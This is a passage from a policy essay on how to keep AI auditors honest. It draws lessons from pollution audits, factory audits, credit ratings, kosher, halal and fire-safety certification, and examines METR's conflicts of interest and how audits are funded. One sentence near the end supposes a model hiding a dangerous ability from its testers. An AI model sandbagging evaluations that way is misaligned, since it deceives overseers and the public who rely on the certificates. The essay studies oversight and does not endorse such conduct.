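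India's national rules of 2025 only partly follow the experiment. They bar auditors from having financial or other relationships with the plants they audit, but let plants hire auditors and don't address the conflict of interest that payment creates, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules leave room for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

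### What factory audits add

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, underpay workers or lock fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits had trapped some of the workers inside.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all men.

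The last result may arise because workers and managers are more open with different auditors. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories are women, who speak more openly to female auditors, and most managers are men, who may find it harder to open up to women. A team of men and women could therefore learn more from both groups. The equivalent for an AI audit might be a team that both engineers and content reviewers are willing to talk to.

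The study compares audits of the same factory under different conditions, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the results. It also adjusts for whether the factory knew the auditors were coming and how many earlier audits it had had. But nobody assigned the auditors or the payers at random. If brands tended to make suppliers pay once conditions had improved, for example, those audits would find fewer violations even if the auditors were honest. The researchers' interviews suggested that brands didn't decide this way, but they can't rule it out.

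Short and colleagues also had no back-checks. They counted the violations that auditors reported, so a lower count could mean either a lenient auditor or a better factory. The findings are therefore associations. The finding about payment is more credible than the ones about gender or training because it matches the result of the Gujarat experiment.

The most useful finding for AI is that auditors with more auditing experience reported more violations, while those more familiar with a client reported fewer. All the auditors worked for one company, so the result on repeat visits concerns individuals, not firms. It supports changing the people on a team even if the same firm keeps the contract.

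### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Some credit rating agencies charge the issuer, while others charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This pattern would be expected if fees were softening the ratings, and is harder to explain by a difference in the agencies' methods alone.

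In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average, and that this difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974.

Both studies are observational. Investors aren't neutral either, since one who already owns a bond may prefer a flattering rating. Investor payment also has no exact equivalent in AI. A hospital could pay for an audit of a model it wants to use, but it would pay to check only what matters to it, and its rivals could wait for the results without paying. Nobody would be paying on behalf of third parties the model might harm.

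### Capture without money

Familiarity can lead an auditor to serve a client's interests even if the client pays them nothing. A returning auditor tends to look again at the problems they found last time, and may come to see things as the managers do. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Its staff must by now know far better than a newcomer where to look, but they may also share more of Anthropic's assumptions.

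Hoping to work for a developer also gives an evaluator a reason not to annoy it. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No" for conflicts of employment, because its question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so the weakness is the checklist's narrow question rather than concealment by METR.

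The same gap exists for people who have just left a developer. A contributor to METR's May 2026 report on several companies, including OpenAI, had recently worked at OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. AI evaluators would lose little by adopting both rules, since former employees could still contribute what they know.

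Ties to a competitor can also bias an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still owns its stake. If Anthropic does still own it, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the work at OpenAI on that basis.

The hardest tie to regulate is the auditor's hope of being invited back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this dependence influenced the design of the process, including an option for companies to exit silently. METR would not have needed to offer that option if the companies had been required to take part.

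### The dispute over evaluators' social circle

In September 2026, critics objected to the ties that METR and other evaluators have to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk research. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

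Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would have to step aside from an audit, and adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

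Gyges also points out that METR received $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same pattern across the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations behind AEF-1. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that checked those companies. The essay also criticises METR using METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust its assessment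 materially less.

METR takes no money from AI companies and publishes the conflicts it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials defended the ties between evaluators and AI companies to Curi, saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is true and explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

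METR's published findings are better evidence in its favour. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would probably not have published that verdict, though a friendly evaluator might still fail to ask some awkward questions.

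The critics' two complaints also imply opposite errors. Friendship with a developer's staff should make an evaluator too lenient, while effective altruism's concern with catastrophe might make an evaluator too quick to see signs of it, or not interested enough in everyday harms such as bias. An evaluator's donor list doesn't show which error, if either, it makes. A certification scheme could find out by having people from outside the circle, such as university engineers or security testers, repeat some of the evaluator's work and compare the results.

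### Ways to pay for AI audits

Many AI assessors are small and could easily come to depend on one developer's contracts, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. Other sources of funding create different kinds of dependence.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The company that creates the risk pays for the audit | The auditor can lose the client | Most commercial audit firms |
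| Donations | No developer can cut off the money directly | Donors may own shares in developers, or all share one outlook | METR, AVERI |
| Free computing power | Evaluators can run expensive tests | The developer can withdraw it | METR, Transluce |
| A levy on all developers | No developer controls its own auditor's income | Someone has to collect the money and appoint auditors | Gujarat's fixed charge |
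| Insurers | They lose money if a certified product fails | The policy limits how much they can lose | AIUC |
| Public bodies | They don't need developers' money | Politicians may interfere, and staff may be too few | The US government's AI testing centre |

METR relies mainly on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. Its founder Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explained that this policy is costly because METR must compete with those companies for staff.

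METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars and so amount to payment. The objection is stronger for the tokens METR uses in its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to buy, than for those it uses to test the developer's model, which are like a factory owner letting the inspector in. An evaluator could meet most of the objection by paying for the tokens it uses in its own work or publishing their value.

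Transluce's unpaid pilot at OpenAI also uses free computing power. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes auditing but does no audits. It had raised $7.5 million by then, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, AIUC, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. METR would have to refuse some of that money. AVERI has less need to refuse it because it doesn't judge particular developers, but its recommendations about standards could still favour its donors. AIUC, for instance, sells insurance and owns a standard, and would gain from wider demand for audits.

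Commercial firms that audit AI models generally charge the company they examine, as auditors do in most industries. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, because a false pass costs them money. Kahn reports that they may start to require audits before covering a developer or a business that relies on AI. But they have no financial reason to care about damage above the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses that amount whether an accident does $50 million of damage or $10 billion. It will therefore care more about frequent, moderate failures than about rare disasters.

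A public body avoids these commercial pressures but can face political ones. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government that wants its country's developers to beat foreign competitors might prefer reassuring results. A public body can also lack staff, and Gujarat's regulator had too few to use the reports it received.

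A levy comes closest to the Gujarat design. If six frontier developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, and back-checks added 20%, the levy would have to raise $21.6 million a year. That is $3.6 million per developer, which is small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Choosing who controls the money is the difficult part. If the developers' trade association controlled it, the auditors would depend on the developers as a group.

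### Can random assignment work with six developers?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while the White House accord covers six AI companies and only a few organisations can audit a frontier model. Random assignment could still help, because its main purpose is to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor.

Suppose five auditors each pass 90% of sound systems. Four pass 10% of unsound ones, but the fifth passes 60%. If developers can choose, those with unsound systems will go to the fifth auditor, and sound systems will be only 1.5 times as likely to be certified as unsound ones (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). If auditors are assigned by lottery, unsound systems pass 20% of the time on average, and the ratio rises to 4.5. With only two auditors, one strict and one lenient, a lottery would give a ratio of about 2.6. Random assignment therefore helps even when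 there are few auditors, but a single lenient one then weakens the certificate more.

Back-checks would have to change more. If there were six audits a year and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, about 26% of years would have no back-checks. A scheme for frontier AI should instead repeat a random part of every audit, perhaps a fifth of the tests and interviews. The auditor shouldn't know in advance which part.

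Conflicts of interest shrink the field further. If the rules excluded any organisation with a tie to the developer, the developer could get rid of a strict auditor by offering one of its staff a job. Excluding only the individual would be safer and would keep the organisation in the draw. Developers could also promise not to recruit from the pool of auditors during an audit and for a year afterwards.

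The shortage of qualified people is the most serious obstacle. Few people have both the technical and governance skills needed, and the companies that need auditing often hire them away, as Kahn notes. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. A scheme could then draw individuals at random from a common list, which would allow many more possible teams than there are organisations.

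Frontier auditors also need months to learn how a developer works, so a new draw every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a client's affairs, but the factory study suggests that familiarity can also weaken audits. A reasonable compromise would be to assign a firm for three years and replace a third of its team each year, so that the team keeps people who know the developer while adding others who see it afresh.

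Certificates for AI agents are an easier place to start. There are many more agents than frontier models, the audits are shorter, and several firms already offer them. AIUC could assign its accredited auditors at random and recheck a sample of their work, much as Gujarat did.

For frontier developers, someone outside management would have to run the draw. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A regulator would be more independent than a company's own trust, and could also stop a developer from leaving the scheme because it dislikes the result of the draw. Even that power has limits, since roughly 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, although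 the state could close them for it.

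## When reputation keeps certifiers honest: kosher, halal and fire safety

Kosher certification lacks almost everything that made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest. A food company chooses its own certifier, pays it and can leave for a rival, and nobody assigns inspectors at random. Yet Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, judges the leading American kosher agencies to be highly reliable. If that is right, fear of losing their reputation can sometimes keep certifiers honest without a regulator.

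### From the plain K to the branded symbol

Early kosher supervision in America was unreliable. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher there was not kosher, and trade and consumer groups put the share at 50% to 65%. Kosher meat was expensive because it needed a trained slaughterer and supervision all the way to the shop, so a butcher could profit by selling ordinary meat at the kosher price. By the late 1930s the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

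In Europe, Jewish community councils had often held legal power to license the slaughter and sale of kosher meat. American rabbis had no such power, and anyone who disliked a rabbi's ruling could join another synagogue.

Makers of packaged food often printed a plain letter K on the label. Shoppers couldn't tell which rabbi stood behind it, and in many cases no rabbi did, according to *Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System* (Jewish Review of Books). *Kosher Without Law* (Sigman, 2004) points out that nobody can register the letter K as a trademark. A careful rabbi therefore couldn't stop a careless one from using the same mark, and neither could earn a reputation through it.

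The Orthodox Union, a federation of synagogues, began certifying food in 1924 and used its own symbol, a U in a circle. Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the service in 1950, promoted certification to food companies as a way to market their products. Kosher shoppers were few but lived mostly in big cities, so attracting them could earn a product better shelf space, where other shoppers would also see it. Rosenberg also had companies pay the central office, which gave its inspectors a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. Between 1945 and 1970, the Orthodox Union grew from 37 client companies to 475.

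### Five conditions and a shared mission

Lytton attributes the agencies' reliability to five features of the market, one of which is demand. A market analyst Lytton interviewed estimates that certification typically accounts for 2% to 20% of a product's sales, so manufacturers will put up with inspections to get it.

Competition between brands can also keep certifiers honest. More than 300 American agencies certify kosher food, and the leading ones compete for trust as well as clients. They train inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law, forbid gifts from clients and publish several alerts a month about their own mistakes. Admitting errors briefly hurts an agency's image but gives shoppers a reason to believe its other certificates.

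The agencies also depend on one another, because one agency's certified vanilla goes into another agency's certified ice cream. The five largest agencies hold more than 80% of the market, so a few people can agree on common standards and shun a certifier that ignores them.

The last condition is a core of vigilant consumers. Only 8% of the Americans who deliberately buy kosher food are religious Jews, but they read labels closely and call the certifying agencies when something looks wrong. *Kashrus Magazine*, a consumer watchdog, paid readers $10 for reporting an unknown symbol or a labelling problem, and it reported more than 200 mislabelled products a year, according to Sigman.

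These shoppers can't taste whether food is kosher, but they notice contradictions, such as a dairy-free label on a product that lists milk powder as an ingredient. The other 92% benefit from their vigilance without checking anything themselves.

Lytton adds a religious mission to the five conditions. Many observant Jews believe that eating non-kosher food, even by mistake, harms the soul, and that causing another Jew to eat it is a grievous sin. An inspector who believes this has a reason to be careful even when nobody would discover a false pass. The five market conditions protect much less well in that case, because they work mainly through the fear of discovery.

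### Following the vinegar

When a food company wants to use an ingredient, the certifier of the finished food has to decide whether to trust the ingredient's certificate. According to OK Kosher's *Exclusive Insight*, one large agency generally accepts the certificates of some agencies, generally rejects those of others and judges the rest case by case. It asks how often the other agency makes unannounced visits and how that agency tracks ingredients. It typically refuses an ingredient if the factory also makes a non-kosher version, because workers could mix up the two.

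A lax certifier's clients therefore lose sales, because manufacturers with stricter certifiers can't use their ingredients. This gives a company that makes vanilla or vinegar a commercial reason to choose a strict certifier, when the usual temptation is to choose a lax one.

A scandal in 1986 showed how well this worked. Jewish Review of Books traces the ingredient through five steps:

1. Sofecia, a French company, distilled alcohol from the grape skins and pulp left over from winemaking.
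2. OK, one of the four largest agencies at the time, certified the alcohol as kosher.
3. A supplier made vinegar from it.
4. Acme put the vinegar in its chopped herring, which another agency, Kof-K, certified.
5. Rabbi Eliyahu Shuman of a third agency, Star-K, saw the herring in the Passover section of a Maryland supermarket.

Shuman only wanted to check whether the herring was kosher for Passover, when alcohol from wheat or corn is forbidden. Shuman asked the herring company where its vinegar came from, then asked the vinegar supplier, and finally asked Sofecia, which said the alcohol came from grapes. Wine and its derivatives are kosher only if Jews make them, so the herring had never been kosher at any time of year, and neither had the pickles, ketchup and mustard made with the same alcohol.

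The agencies couldn't tell which batches contained the alcohol, so they ordered manufacturers to destroy everything suspect, and some factories needed ritual cleaning. Rival agencies suggested to OK's clients that they switch. OK's director, Berel Levy, replied that Sofecia had misled OK, and that vinegar companies under the rivals' own supervision had been buying the alcohol since 1980, when nobody checked it.

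If Levy was right, the agencies, despite checking one another, missed the problem for about six years and then found it by luck. Seven weeks after the discovery, the president of an association of Orthodox synagogues complained that consumers still had no complete list of affected products. But the agencies acted on each other's mistake at great expense, and they later built a rapid alert system and computerised their records. The Orthodox Union now tracks more than 1.5 million ingredients.

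### What a certifier has to lose

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models when a certifier's reputation is worth more to it than a bribe. Producers come to the certifier one after another. Each can pay the normal fee for an honest examination, or the certifier can offer a top grade in return for a bribe. Customers learn a product's quality when they use it, and they never again believe a certifier that lied. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all the profit it would earn later by staying honest.

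Future profit is worth less than profit today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. For a certifier that earns $1 million a year, the future profit at stake is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 million dollars today, so it would refuse any smaller bribe. In general, future profit is worth δ/(1 − δ) times the yearly profit, where δ is the discount factor.

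Strausz assumes that customers always find out. If they find out only some of the time, the certifier stays honest when

*probability of detection × lost future profit > gain from the false pass.*

With a 10% chance of detection, the certifier in the example expects to lose 0.1 × $9 million = $0.9 million. It will therefore resist cheating only when the gain is below that amount, which is less than one year's profit. This condition has the same form as the one Bolton and colleagues found for credit rating agencies.

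Thin profits make dishonesty more tempting, so Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees. If products range in value from 0 to 1, examinations cost nothing and the discount factor is 0.9, the fee has to be at least 0.13 to keep a single certifier honest. If two certifiers split the work equally, each has half as much to lose, and no fee is high enough. Price competition in the model therefore leaves one certifier with the whole market.

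Kosher food partly fits this prediction. The Orthodox Union's symbol is on more than two-thirds of the kosher-certified items in American supermarkets. But the agency has strong rivals, and Lytton thinks their competition helps make certification reliable. The two accounts differ because real rivals look for each other's mistakes, which would add nothing in Strausz's model, where customers catch every lie unaided. If a rival took half of a certifier's business but raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the certifier's expected loss from a false pass would rise from $0.9 million to $1.35 million.

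Strausz also questions the American law that stopped accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audit, because consulting profits give an auditor more to lose if it is caught lying. That argument holds if clients take their consulting work elsewhere after a scandal, but fails if they do so after a strict audit, as New York drivers left garages that failed their cars.

Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by publishing less precise results, because this limits the bribes producers could offer. The public then learns less from each certificate.

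### Why the number of clients matters

Each producer in Strausz's basic model appears only once, but most real certifiers have regular clients they can lose by being strict. Suppose the certifier earning $1 million a year has several equally profitable clients, and any client it refuses to certify leaves for good. If it gives a false pass, it has a 10% chance of being caught and losing everything.

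| Number of equal clients | Future profit lost by refusing one | Expected loss from a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.5 million | $0.9 million | False pass |
| 6 | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | False pass |
| 10 | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | Equal |
| 50 | $180,000 | $0.9 million | Honesty |
| 475 | About $19,000 | $0.9 million | Honesty |

The table rests on the rule that honesty is profitable only if the chance of detection is greater than the client's share of the certifier's profit. If all clients were the same size, the Orthodox Union, with its 475 companies in 1970, would have needed a detection rate above about 0.2%, while a certifier with six clients would need one above about 17%.

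### How good the evidence is

Lytton gives two main sets of figures on errors. The Orthodox Union certifies about half a million products a year, and its lawyers investigate about 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and act on about 50. New York State inspectors made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 food factories between 2005 and 2010, found only four violations and issued sixteen warnings.

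The state's figures are more convincing because they don't come from the agencies. But a factory visit might easily miss a problem like Sofecia's, which lay several steps back in the supply chain. Neither set of figures comes from rechecking a random sample of the agencies' work, the method that exposed Gujarat's auditors. Lytton acknowledges that the evidence isn't conclusive.

The comparison with 1925 also makes the agencies look a little better than they should, because the old estimates are for meat and the new figures are for packaged food. Inspecting a factory costs very little per jar, so a manufacturer saves almost nothing by cheating, whereas a butcher could save a lot on every cut. Some of the improvement may have come from this weaker incentive to cheat rather than from the agencies' concern for their reputations.

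The good record also belongs to only a small part of the industry. One of Sigman's interviewees estimated that about 70% of agencies fall outside the Orthodox mainstream. Agencies generally don't publish their exact standards, so many shoppers rely on a few well-known symbols. *The Search for Credible Information in Social and Environmental Global Governance* (Starobin and Weinthal, 2010) similarly finds that many third-party certifiers lack credibility, and attributes the success of others partly to trust and social ties.

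### Four tests of the account

In March 2013, the day before Passover, news broke that the owner of Doheny, the largest seller of kosher meat in Los Angeles, had been smuggling in repackaged meat of unknown origin. The supervisor had unlocked the door for deliveries and then left on personal business. In *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food*, Lytton considers the aftermath a sign of health in kosher certification. Several restaurants left the certifier, the Rabbinical Council of California, for a rival. The council then asked the Orthodox Union, a competitor "to a degree" by its own description, to audit its work at three restaurants.

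Reputation mattered here, but only after the supervisor had failed at the most basic part of the job. The punishment was also milder than in Strausz's model, since the council lost some clients but survived. If a scandal costs the certifier in the earlier example only a fifth of its future profit, the largest bribe it can resist falls from $900,000 to $180,000.

In May 2008, federal agents arrested 389 workers in an immigration raid at Agriprocessors in Postville, Iowa, then the country's largest kosher slaughterhouse. Accusations of child labour and mistreatment followed, and a court later convicted the plant's manager of financial fraud. None of this meant the meat wasn't kosher, but many customers had assumed that a religious seal implied decent treatment of workers. Conservative rabbis proposed a separate ethical seal to cover how workers were treated.

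People make the same mistake about food safety. Many buy kosher food because they think it is safer, but the head of Star-K says the agency's inspectors are not trained as health inspectors (*Kosher certification a model for improving private food safety audits*, Food Safety News, 2013). A certifier's reputation protects the quality that the seal's most vigilant readers check, but it may not protect the other qualities that people assume the seal covers.

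In Israel, the official kosher certifier can't easily lose its customers. Under a 1983 law, only the state's Chief Rabbinate and those it authorises can certify a business as kosher. The rabbinate has the concentration that Strausz recommends, but a restaurant that considers it careless can't simply hire someone better, so the rabbinate loses little business when it makes mistakes. Businesses have often paid their supervisors directly, the arrangement that Rosenberg abolished at the Orthodox Union. Many strictly observant Israelis also look for a second, private seal, which suggests that they don't find the official one sufficient. Lytton and Motti Talias discussed attempts to reform the system in a 2014 article in the Jewish Review of Books. In 2017, Israel's High Court allowed restaurants to describe their own standards as long as they didn't call themselves kosher.

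The case of the Peanut Corporation of America suggests that reputation does not keep certifiers honest in every food market. A private auditor rated the company "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that killed nine people. Federal inspectors then found dead rodents, holes in the roof and stagnant water at its plants. Lytton writes in an essay for the Cato Institute that competition among auditors can reward low prices and lenient demands.

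The people who ate the peanuts had never heard of the auditor, so they couldn't look for a better one. Some of the companies that bought the peanuts wanted little more than a document for their files. Nestlé, by contrast, had sent its own inspectors to the supplier's plants years earlier and decided not to buy. Kellogg relied on the audits that the supplier had paid for. A buyer further along the supply chain can be an excellent check, but only if it cares whether the certificate is true.

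### Halal: when nobody sets the terms

Halal food is food that Islamic law permits. Its buyers have much the same problem as kosher shoppers, but in many countries their certifiers face much weaker discipline. *Hallmarking Halal* (van Waarden and van Dalen, 2011) estimated that the Netherlands had 30 to 40 halal certifiers, five or six of them major. Anyone with a printer could become a certifier. One website let shopkeepers fill in their own details on a ready-made certificate.

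Some imams certified butchers they knew personally, and one certifier told the researchers about an imam who had approved a sick cow. Two young auditing graduates tried to set up an umbrella body to sort out the confusing logos. The existing certifiers didn't respond, so the graduates founded another certifier with its own logo.

This market had plenty of demand and competition. But the certifiers disagreed about whether slaughterers may stun animals first, how often to inspect and how far back to trace ingredients. A shopper who saw a cheap certificate couldn't easily tell whether the certifier was careless or sincerely held a more lenient view. Supermarkets wanted some evidence of inspection but bargained hard over the price. Van Waarden and van Dalen saw signs of a race to the bottom, though much of their evidence comes from certifiers, who had reason to criticise their rivals.

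The Muslim Observer's *Are Bad Halal Certifiers Driving the Good Certifiers Out?* makes the same complaint about North America, where it says some certifiers are little more than desktop operations in basements and apartments. This is the same problem as in the used-car market, where bad cars drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

Unlike kosher certification, Dutch halal certification lacked a few dominant agencies that could refuse each other's certificates. For exports, foreign governments partly filled that role, and they have more influence than any shopper because they can turn back a whole shipment. Saudi Arabia, for example, once blacklisted the Netherlands over problems in the halal trade.

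In Malaysia, Indonesia and the Gulf states, public bodies certify halal food or authorise others to do so, according to Bowen's *Proving Halal to European Muslims*. In 2012, a Malaysian legal order reserved halal certification for the federal Islamic affairs department and the state religious authorities. The order ended the confusion caused by rival domestic logos but did not stop fraud. In December 2020 Malaysian newspapers reported that a ring had imported uncertified meat and repackaged it with false halal marks, allegedly with the help of corrupt officials.

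Indonesia has also moved control of halal certification to the state. Accredited inspection bodies examine a product, and the government agency BPJPH then issues the certificate, according to Agroberichten Buitenland's *Indonesia latest halal certification news 2026* (2026). An inspector who wants to please a client therefore can't issue the certificate alone. But the company still picks its inspection body, so it can look for a lenient one. BPJPH has certified 9.6 million products, according to Arab News' *Indonesia to make halal certification mandatory from October*, so it can hardly re-examine many of them itself.

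Indonesia began requiring halal certification for food and drink from larger firms in 2024 and set a much wider mandate to start on 18 October 2026, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia urges firms to apply for halal permits before deadline*. The wider mandate also covers goods such as cosmetics. DFAT's *Complying Indonesian halal requirements*, guidance from Australia's foreign ministry, gives a later date of October 2028 for imported food and drink. A regulation of June 2026 made penalties more specific by matching each violation to a sanction, and it lets companies appeal, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *BPJPH Issues Administrative Sanctions Regulation Ahead of October 2026 Mandatory Halal Expansion* (2026).

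A mandate guarantees demand for certification, but a manufacturer that seeks it to avoid a penalty needs only a seal the government accepts, rather than one that would win over careful shoppers. The quality of the scheme then depends on how well the government checks the inspectors.

### Insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) certified products for fire insurers, who had both money at stake and the skill to notice mistakes. In 1895 the engineer William Henry Merrill obtained funding from the insurers' national board to test building materials and electrical appliances, and his operation became UL. By 1922 its label was on 500 million products, up from 50 million in 1915.

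Ordinary buyers couldn't judge a product's fire safety, but insurers gave manufacturers a strong reason to obtain UL's label by making cover conditional on approved materials. Insurers also investigated fires, which made certification failures more likely to be detected. If a certified product had caused a fire, they could find out whether the product broke the standard or the standard was too weak, and tell UL.

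Merrill relied on more than reputation. UL charged the same testing fee whether a product passed or failed, banned gifts and moved inspectors between routes in larger regions. Councils of outsiders with no commercial interest in the products had to approve its test results. In 1916 UL stopped depending on the insurers' money and began supporting itself with manufacturers' fees, but insurers still sat on the councils and could refuse to rely on a bad label.

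The evidence for UL's success is historical, and Lytton draws it mainly from two scholars, Scott Knowles and Ross Cheit. Knowles credits UL with leading the new fire safety profession when governments lacked the expertise and the will to act. Cheit studied private safety standards from the 1970s and 1980s and found that most were reasonable, and that those that erred were more often too strict than too lax. He also thought UL invested too little in research, while some manufacturers complained that its standards were too high and favoured their competitors. None of this shows how many fires the label itself prevented, because building codes and fire services changed over the same years.

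### Which of these supports AI has

Demand for AI certificates exists, but its source matters. Corporate customers who ask for proof that an AI agent is secure may know which certificates are rigorous, as kosher shoppers do, or may only need a document, as Kellogg did. For frontier models, much of the pressure comes from the White House accord and laws such as Illinois's, so developers may want whichever auditor is easiest to satisfy.

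Downstream deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, could be in the ketchup maker's position. A hospital software firm inherits the faults of the model it builds on, so the firm's certifier has a reason to ask who evaluated that model. The certifier could refuse reports from evaluators who had too little access to the model, much as OK Kosher refuses weak certificates.

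This is harder with AI than with vinegar for two reasons. A kosher certifier can't ignore an ingredient, because a single forbidden one can make the whole food non-kosher, but an AI certifier can limit its scope to the agent and exclude the model. A ketchup maker can also easily buy other vinegar, while a software firm has only a few frontier models to choose from. The owner of an agent standard could solve the scope problem by requiring an accepted evaluation of the underlying model for every agent certificate.

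AI insurers could learn from claims, as fire insurers did. An agent that issues wrong refunds or leaks customers' data will cause losses fairly often, so an insurer with enough policies could compare the losses from certified and uncertified agents. Catastrophes would be too rare to leave a useful claims record, so an insurer couldn't tell a good frontier certificate from a bad one before a catastrophe happened.

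AI also has rival evaluators, and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum could share warnings and agree on minimum terms, as the kosher agencies do through their trade association. However, an evaluator who doubts a rival's report on a frontier model usually can't see the evidence behind it, whereas Shuman could expose another agency's mistake by buying a jar of herring and making a few enquiries.

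Users can catch some failures. A customer will notice an invented refund policy, and a security researcher may find a way to extract private data. Readers could also look for differences between a certificate and the product on sale, such as a newer version or an extra tool. A certifier could pay a reward for each mismatch they find, as *Kashrus Magazine* did. But no ordinary user would notice that a model had hidden a dangerous ability from its testers.

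A sense of mission helps keep kosher inspectors reliable, and it may be what AI evaluators share most fully with them. UL's engineers, some of whom called themselves "anti-combustion missionaries", accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere, and METR's staff give up the salaries that AI companies offer. Lytton says long personal relationships between certifiers and their clients also support reliability, but Short and colleagues found that auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations. Close ties with other certifiers and with the people who rely on the seal are probably safer than close ties with clients.

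Parts of the AI market differ most in how many clients a certifier would have. For a certifier with 200 similar agent companies as clients, honesty would be more profitable if the detection rate were just over 0.5%, which insurers, deployers and annoyed customers could plausibly achieve. A certifier that depended on six frontier developers would need a rate of more than 17%, for failures that may stay hidden for years, so keeping each client's fees would be worth more to it than protecting its reputation.

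## Deciding who may certify and who supervises them

A supervisor can make honesty profitable where reputation doesn't. In the example from the previous section, a certifier with six equal clients stays honest only if a false pass has more than a 17% chance of losing it all its business. Suppose a supervisor repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, spots 90% of the false passes among them and strikes off every certifier it catches. The chance is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, just above the threshold. If the supervisor strikes off only half of those it catches, the chance falls to 9%, and giving a false pass is again more profitable than being honest.

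### Accreditation

An accreditor examines a certifier before approving it and at intervals afterwards. The accreditor's assessors read the certifier's procedures and files and watch some of its auditors at work on a client's premises. Accreditors from other countries examine the accreditor, under international agreements that help a certificate from one country be accepted in another.

The standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier may not sell consulting on management systems. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that company. The people who audit a company can't also decide whether to certify it.

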